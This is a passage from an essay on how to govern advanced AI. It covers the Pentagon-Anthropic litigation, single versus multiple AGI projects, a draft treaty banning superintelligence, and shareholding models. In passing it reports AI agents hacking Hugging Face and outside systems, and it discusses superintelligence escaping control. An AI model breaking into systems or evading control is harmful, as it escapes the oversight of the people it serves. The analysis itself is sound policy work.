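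Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act and compel it to serve without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March the official who had written the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

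Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The first law covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic also went beyond what the law allowed. MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to pick another supplier by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal.

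The other case, brought under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude, by the department or its contractors, was a security risk that the law covers.

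Both rulings can stand because they concern separate laws, and together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. They are still hard to reconcile, because Lin thought the record was thin and written to justify a punishment, while the appeals judges thought a cabinet official was doing his job by weighing the risks of a new technology.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

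The two courts ruled on retaliation, procedure and the meaning of procurement laws. Neither decided whether an AI may kill without human supervision, or who should decide that. Where Congress has not legislated, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to whichever official places the order, even though the phrase sounds like deference to Congress. Anthropic wanted to keep that decision for itself in two areas. Hegseth had the better claim to speak for voters, but Anthropic had a reasonable worry about what the law left open. A statute on military AI would have addressed both points, but there was none, so the outcome depended on which side could hurt the other more.

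The Pentagon could risk losing Anthropic as a supplier because it had others. Competition also allowed Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon, since it was an independent company with other customers. If a single national project had been developing AI, there would have been no outside company to object.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, carefully compares having one Western project with having several. They define centralising as merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader, and they treat "Western" as more or less American. They ask how centralising would affect racing, theft and the concentration of power.

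A single national project would have no domestic rivals to race. The benefit may be modest, because teams within the project could still compete, and because regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

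A national project's effect on racing with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. Pooling American chips might lengthen that lead and allow time to pause, as MacAskill hopes a joint project would. Hadshar and Davidson list several ways this could go wrong. China might centralise too, perhaps more efficiently. An American project might become bureaucratic and less inventive, or provoke China into blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

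Whether centralising would reduce theft is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a much more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and perhaps sooner, before its defences were ready. A merger wouldn't reduce the number of employees and buildings, which accounts for some of the risk. Centralising would probably do more to stop criminals and minor powers than to stop China, which has the skill to attempt a difficult theft and would have more reason to try.

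The comparison is less balanced on concentration of power, where a single project looks worse. If it had no rivals, few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government, because a president can give one project far more attention than any of five. Hadshar and Davidson worry that all this would leave fewer independent centres of power and make a coup easier. A charter could limit the project's lobbying and require it to license its models to competing companies. But those in charge of the project could change the licensing policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive.

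Their tentative best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. Their firmest claim is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They would reconsider if several projects proved impossible to secure, if regulation failed to restrain racing among American companies, or if China could not speed up in response. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and concede that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion. They think how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen.

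Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can get involved through defence contracts rather than a single project. To stop one developer from pulling far ahead, regulators could require it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if a single project were certain, it would be better to start designing a good one early.

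### What their readers objected to

Some readers thought the comparison left out the most important danger, which is that each project that builds AGI adds another chance of disaster, and the world may not recover from even one. If each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, five projects together carry a risk of 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. The real difference between one project and five is probably smaller, because the companies use similar methods and are likely to make the same mistakes. A merger would also leave the Chinese projects in place, and if it made the race with them worse, the remaining American project might have a risk well above 5%.

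Another reader pointed out that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. This is a good objection if the rivals have similarly capable models, because a thief needs to steal only one set of weights. The government could address it by setting one strict security standard for all the projects, which would bring much of the bureaucracy of a national project without the merger.

Readers also disagreed about how centralising would affect the speed of AI development. One expected it to slow AI down massively, and cited nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different designs in the 1960s until most of the money went to one type of reactor. Others replied that fusion was slow because it was hard and had to wait for better magnets. Someone who wants more time for safety research might welcome the delay, but it would defeat the argument for pooling chips to build a longer lead.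 A related criticism was that Hadshar and Davidson compare the two arrangements at the same date, when they should compare them at the same level of capability. If a merged project reaches dangerous AI two years earlier, society has two years less to prepare.

The most practical compromise would limit the national project to safety tests and the first and most expensive stage of training. Five or more private companies would then adapt the models and sell them. This would avoid both a domestic race to train bigger models and a monopoly over their use. But the project would still have the most powerful model before anyone else, and somebody would have to make sure the project never used it.

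### Whether a national race would make the nation safer

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a national race to build superintelligence would endanger the American security and democracy it is meant to protect. They start from two assumptions made by the race's supporters, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to know it. On those assumptions, China would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project as it neared completion. The race would also leave less time to make the AI controllable. Even if the United States won, the few people in charge of the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China.

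Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states to build advanced AI as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. An openly declared Manhattan Project would therefore be one of the worst signals a government could send, because it would lead the other side to expect a race.

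A government that doubts superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, but also less reason to race. The argument against racing is weaker against the view that the advantage would be very valuable but too small to start a war over. It is also weaker if one side thinks it can move fast and still keep the AI under control, since that side may prefer winning to mutual restraint. If Beijing would race regardless, American restraint would give China the lead. Even governments that accept the whole argument would need a way to check that the other side had stopped.

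## A treaty that stops superintelligence until rules are agreed

If the United States and China would both rather hold back than race, they could agree that nobody builds superintelligence for now. Governments would then have deliberately decided that no one should control superintelligence yet.

The case for such a treaty rests mainly on safety. Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and they cannot confidently predict how a system will act in situations unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to fix this in time, and that regulators and international bodies don't know how to fix it either. A joint or national project would have the same problem. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the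 chance of extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while most gave lower odds. The argument can hold even with a lower figure, because regulators already impose strict rules against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

Even if a developer made superintelligence obedient, Scher and colleagues expect that perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. Nobody would have elected these people, and no existing government answers to everyone a superintelligence would affect.

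A pause also keeps other choices open. Governments that stop now can still set up a joint project or license private companies in ten years, but they may be unable to regain control of a superintelligence that has escaped. This advantage depends on whether whoever runs the pause is willing to end it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses.

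The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training a model whether it will have that ability, so the draft limits computing instead and treats any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the think tank Future of Life Institute, likewise argues for stopping before AGI.

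| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and safety tests |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

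The upper limit, the same as MAGIC's, would rule out training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about four times as much computing as the limit allows.

Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use for prohibited training.

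These limits would not hold for long without a ban on some research. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need less than 10<sup>22</sup> in five years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Governments could not fund such research or let anyone teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to make the treaty last without doing so.

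An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to approve every new measure, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that tracks chips and adjusts the limits. The head of that body could change a limit alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days.

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a country was building superintelligence could act alone against that country, even if it had never joined the treaty. The member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had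 ended and annex no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It's hard to see who could enforce this requirement against either of the council's two founders, both of which have nuclear weapons.

The voting rules also protect the United States and China. The council must unanimously approve any surprise inspection, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could probably also stop the council from finding that an air strike it had carried out was unjustified. Each could still watch the other through its intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites.

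### Who would end the ban, and who would be in control afterwards

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The institute's own polling found 64% support, and 5% support for continuing as now, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

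People who disagree about almost everything else can sign a statement this short, partly because it leaves open which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus, and whether "the public" means Americans, the citizens of every country with an AI industry, or everyone.

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project. Governments could also ask for solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. Agreement on the methods would be the hardest condition to meet, because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems more capable than the treaty allows anyone to build. Scher and colleagues doubt that building somewhat more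 capable AI to do the alignment research would work instead, because that AI might itself be misaligned or unable to solve the problem quickly enough.

None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles. The agreement has no end date, and changing its purpose or permanently raising its limits requires the approval of both the United States and China. Either country could keep the ban in force after the rest of the world thought it safe to lift, perhaps to win better terms. Together, they could lift it over everyone else's objections. Other members could recommend amendments at a conference every three years, but the council could ignore their recommendations.

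The draft doesn't settle who would control superintelligence afterwards. A "globally monitored" project could belong to one company, one country or all countries, and those monitoring it wouldn't necessarily control it.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote the 2023 MAGIC proposal, which said who should eventually control the technology. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published by Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti makes a simpler case: superintelligence would pursue its own objectives instead of serving as a weapon or tool for whoever built it. If so, nobody would have any control to share out, and no country would have an interest in building it. This gives rivals a good reason to sign a ban, but only until someone finds a reliable way to make superintelligence obey, when governments would again want to be first.

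Governments that can't agree on who should have superintelligence may still agree to ban it for now. They might then put off the harder negotiation until the pressure to end the ban is intense. MacAskill's interim treaty at least sets a date for permanent arrangements, which the institute's draft does not.

### Whether a ban would keep today's leaders ahead

Companies that trained large models before the treaty could keep selling them, while newcomers could not train anything as large. This advantage would shrink if other companies could run good models already released openly. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit in mid-2025, many with public weights. But a company with a strong private model would still have a product that no newcomer could legally build.

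Countries would face a similar barrier. The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members. The council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. A country with no chip industry when the treaty began would therefore need permission from two competitors to build one.

Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects existing power and could admit other members later, and that a smaller group of governments can change the rules more quickly. The United States would also sacrifice the chance to extend its technological lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Washington will find a joint halt less attractive the larger and more lasting it believes its lead to be.

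### Lost benefits, secret projects and powerful inspectors

A halt might last for decades and could delay medicines and other discoveries for as long. Scher and colleagues would leave current models running and allow research on particular uses such as drug discovery and self-driving cars. That would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that require a more capable general model.

Whether a treaty is worth the benefits it would forgo depends heavily on the risk of extinction. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. A 0.1% chance means eight million, and delaying medical advances by decades could plausibly lead to more deaths than that.

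The treaty would probably be more burdensome now than when Scher and colleagues wrote it. They wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that was dangerous in ordinary use, because after that governments would have to restrict the model's use as well as further training. They thought the models of August 2025 had not obviously reached that point. By June 2026 Miotti was quoting the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A treaty signed now might have to restrict the use of some existing models too.

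Secret projects are a more direct threat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but clusters of fewer than a hundred could be very hard to find. They propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum. They admit that leaders may have to choose between the risk that someone is cheating and the risk of ending the agreement. If everyone else has stopped, a country that cheated successfully could be the only one with superintelligence, which supporters of the ban want to avoid even more than a race.

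Miotti compares the task to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and points out that nobody has used one in war since 1945. But Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty, and they think even one superintelligence would be too many.

Critics also worry about the power needed to enforce the ban. The council would know where most of the world's AI chips were and could require them to have remote off switches. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this power, but think the risk is smaller than that of letting a few people own a superintelligence.

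That reply compares the ban with an especially bad result of competition, so it will not persuade someone who expects many developers to share power. But the council would also have less power than an owner of superintelligence, since it could stop others from building one without having one itself. A more specific worry is that the armed forces of the two countries that run the treaty could face fewer physical checks than a university, because the draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, including military ones.

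### What leaders said at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a joint appeal as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as a call for binding safety measures. The appeal, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members only to "explore creating" an institution to set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels. The appeal doesn't propose a ban, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

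The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to regulate AI in a final address to the assembly (Slodkowski 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He called for "responsible pacing" (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Any such treaty would need President Trump's agreement, but he rejected every international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*).

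Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published the same day, urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot like that summer's, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, asked for measures that countries could impose without a treaty, including licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. On 28 September his colleague Brakel answered the Finnish and Norwegian appeal with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), which repeated the demand on recursive self-improvement.

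Some legislators want to go further. Bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to support Alex Sobel's bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

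Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once, so they suggest starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration. It would include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The two countries would then share information about their most powerful AI systems, and only later negotiate limits. The September appeal includes some similar early steps, such as common standards and accident reports, but it does not involve the American and Chinese governments, which would have to act first.

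## Private companies with wide ownership and public rules

Private companies already build the most capable AI, so leaving the work with them requires no new treaty or laboratory. It still requires deliberate choices about who may own the companies and what rules they have to follow.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the open global investment model, which Bostrom proposed in 2025. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them, and each company's home country would set its safety rules. He calls this "basically the status quo", or rather an ideal that the status quo roughly approximates. He offers it for comparison with the alternatives and says he has no very strong conviction about it.

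### How open global investment would work

The model has two versions, one with several companies and one with a single company. Competition usually means faster progress and lower prices, but if one company refuses to sell something harmful, another may sell it instead. A single leader would also be freer to pause, as MacAskill wants his joint project to do. The host government could create such a leader by licensing only one company, subsidising it, keeping advanced chips from its competitors and letting it buy those competitors without antitrust trouble. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions, even though the first is close to today's market and the second is a monopoly created by the state.

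The company would then sell shares as widely as possible, including to pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. Foreign governments and their citizens, including China's, could buy too, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. As in a joint project, part-owners would have less reason to race or sabotage, and would get some say in what the company builds. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make China give up its own projects, because Washington could still refuse to sell it the best AI. The host country would also collect most of the tax on the profits, so other countries might prefer a jointly owned project like Intelsat.

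Shares don't have to carry equal votes. Bostrom imagines three classes, A, B and C, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and stresses that the numbers are only an illustration. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, and founders or other key parties might get class C. The proposal doesn't fix the size of each class, but 90% of shares could be in class A, 9% in class B and 1% in class C, for example.

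| Class | Share of the company | Votes per share | Votes for every 100 shares in the company | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 90 | 7.6% |
| B | 9% | 10 | 90 | 7.6% |
| C | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84.7% |

The owners of 1% of the company would have about 85% of the votes. Someone with 0.6% of the company, all of it in class C, could outvote everyone else combined. The 20% limit on each country would do little to prevent this if it applied to shares rather than votes. A country that bought 20% of the company in class A shares would reach the limit with 1.7% of the votes, while a country that bought all of class C would control the company and still be far below the limit.

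Anthropic already works somewhat like this. When Bostrom wrote the paper, ordinary investors could hardly buy into OpenAI or Anthropic, and one reader thought the key step would be to make such companies list on a stock exchange. Anthropic has since chosen to list, at $83 a share (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anyone with a brokerage account can now own some of it, but the co-founders can still outvote these shareholders on most matters through their special share. OpenAI has put off listing until it can, in Sam Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

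### Protecting the company from its own government

The host government could forbid a product, halt work on more advanced models until they met its standards, vet staff and place officials inside the company. In return it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom sees this as a double veto, because a risky model would go ahead only if both the company and the government wanted it, whereas in a national project the government alone would decide.

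Foreign investors would need a reason to believe the promise. Bostrom argues that American property law is a better guarantee than an American treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and the wartime agreement to keep cooperating with Britain on nuclear technology lasted only until 1946. But the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation is part of the Constitution, and foreign shareholders can sue for compensation in American courts.

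Compensation protects an investor's money but doesn't give back control. Bostrom himself cites the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the US military seized in 1876–77 although a treaty had guaranteed them to the Sioux. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, and they have refused the money ever since because they want the land. Shareholders in a nationalised AI company might likewise be paid on time and in full and still lose any say over the AI.

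The company could therefore make itself physically hard to seize by keeping data centres and model weights in several countries. It could also give foreign governments a shared off switch. Each government would hold a cryptographic key and send regular signals to the American data centres, which would run only while enough signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six would have to stop signalling to shut the data centres down. The United States might well reject this for the same reason MacAskill expects it to reject his kill switches.

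Bostrom also relies on politicians and rich people who own shares to oppose confiscation out of self-interest. But they would have much the same reason to oppose a safety regulator, since an order to hold back a very profitable model could cost them as much as a punitive tax. The proposal works only if shareholders are influential enough to stop a government from seizing the company but don't use that influence to stop the government from regulating it.

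### Whether world shareholding is fairer than a national project

Bostrom objects that a project owned by the American state, though it sounds more democratic than a company, would leave out 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything.

If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient of ownership across the world's population would be 0.96, as Bostrom says. Americans are about 4.2% of that population. If people are ordered from the smallest stake to the largest, the curve of their cumulative share of ownership stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises in a straight line to 100%. The area under the curve is ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, and the Gini coefficient is one minus twice that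 area, or 0.958. There is no exact figure for world shareholding. The coefficient for all wealth is about 0.89, and Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares because financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth.

Both numbers indicate extreme inequality. A coefficient of 0.90 is what you would get if one in ten people owned equal shares of everything and the rest owned nothing. The national project's coefficient is what you would get if only one in 24 people owned shares.

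The comparison measures ownership, but Bostrom also draws a conclusion about influence, which holds only if votes roughly follow shares. If a handful of founders held all of class C in the example above, and the remaining 15.3% of votes were as widely spread as the world's shares, the coefficient for votes would be 1 − 0.153 × 0.1, or about 0.985, and control would be more unequal than in the national project.

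Even with one vote per share, a company's owners may not be the people who vote. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom answers that elected politicians also act on behalf of others. That is true, but voters choose politicians to govern them, while few people choose an index fund for its manager's views on AI.

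The coefficient can't show who gains and who loses, either. Compared with an ideal national project, world shareholding gives a stake to prosperous Germans and Indians, while poor Americans lose the equal stake they would have had. The coefficient also leaves out taxes and cheaper products. Bostrom points out that many governments would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on their citizens, and that competing companies would pass some of the benefits on to customers. These are good reasons to expect AI's benefits to spread, but they have little to do with who controls it.

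### Objections to the model

Some readers thought Bostrom had only renamed the present situation. One said the proposal amounted to letting companies do as they like and events unfold as they may. Bostrom replied that governments would regulate the companies, or even partner with them, and that the model is useful partly as a reason to resist nationalisation. Yet today's companies lack most of what would distinguish the model from the present situation, such as binding promises against expropriation and an international safety framework, and only governments can supply these. The American government has lately moved the other way. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic seriously damaged the company without taking any of its property.

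Another reader objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world less safe. This reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, so as not to endorse a new competitor in a dangerous race. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, so the reward could be enormous. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who followed the rules of their time. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on gains above a trillion dollars, but a tax close to 100% would amount to confiscation. His answer doesn't address who holds the votes, which a tax on gains would not change.

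A third objection is that whoever runs a company can use it against everyone else, including its other shareholders. For example, the builders of a superintelligence might train it to favour themselves. Bostrom answers that officials and charity executives abuse their positions too, and that critics would have to show that companies are worse. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers a national project, but it is less convincing to anyone who thinks no small group should have that power.

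The model also depends on courts that protect investors, which China may lack. Bostrom concedes that this makes a Chinese version less likely, but not less desirable if China could offer such protection. He also accepts that the model isn't for people who want to stop AGI altogether, because the paper compares ways of building AGI and doesn't address whether to build it.

### Shares for the public

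Governments could also own part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake, President Trump has held talks about public stakes, and OpenAI has reportedly offered 5%. The White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed in September covers audits and oversight but does not change ownership.

OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. At that valuation, the proposed 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 per American, and the proposed 50% stake would be worth about $2,000 per American. These sums could grow very large if AI replaced much of human work, which is the best argument for taking a stake early.

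The control a stake gives depends on the kind of shares. If the government owned half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have about a quarter of the votes on most matters, because the founders' special share outweighs all the others. A 5% stake would give it about 2.5% of the votes. A government that wanted control more than profit could ask for a "golden share", a single share that can veto certain decisions. Bostrom counts this as soft nationalisation. He does not object to governments buying ordinary shares on the market, but taking half of a company without paying for it would be the kind of expropriation that the model is meant to rule out.

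A government that owns shares in AI companies also loses money when it delays a release. The officials judging a model's risk would then have a financial reason to approve it even if its safety was in doubt. An independent fund could own the shares while a separate agency regulated the companies, although both would probably still answer to the same president.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards, and should make sure they don't break into other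 systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any faults.

The accord creates no legal duties, so nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoers. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission polices companies that deceive consumers, so it is best placed to act if a company breaks a public promise about safety.

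Internal checks depend on executives taking them seriously. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor is harder to ignore, though the company chooses and pays it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire an outside auditor. The accord has no penalty for missing the deadline.

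It is at least a public document, and outsiders can shame a company for breaking a promise only if they can read it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House and the largest AI companies settled on another voluntary framework, which the government kept private.

For now, the courts are a more serious threat to a careless developer. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Lawsuits can make a company pay under existing laws, but only after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for the worst accidents.

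### Companies that slow themselves down

Anthropic's chief executive began calling for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined a law to bring it about. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

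The most unusual part of the plan is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the period. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement that no human takes part in or understands.

Anthropic has taken some smaller steps without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the main one, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, will start in January instead of November. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

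In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
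| 60–90 day wait, in force from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The 14-day waits add up because they apply to each model in turn. The six-week training delay happens once, and Anthropic's other research continues during it, so Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more. The training delay, which made the headlines, is therefore worth much less than the 14-day wait, if Anthropic sticks to the wait.

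Only Anthropic can enforce either promise. Amodei argues that good practice spreads anyway, through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This may well work for measures that are cheap to copy, but a long delay is expensive, and a rival that doesn't copy it gets ahead. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though a six-week delay is only a mild test of investors' patience.

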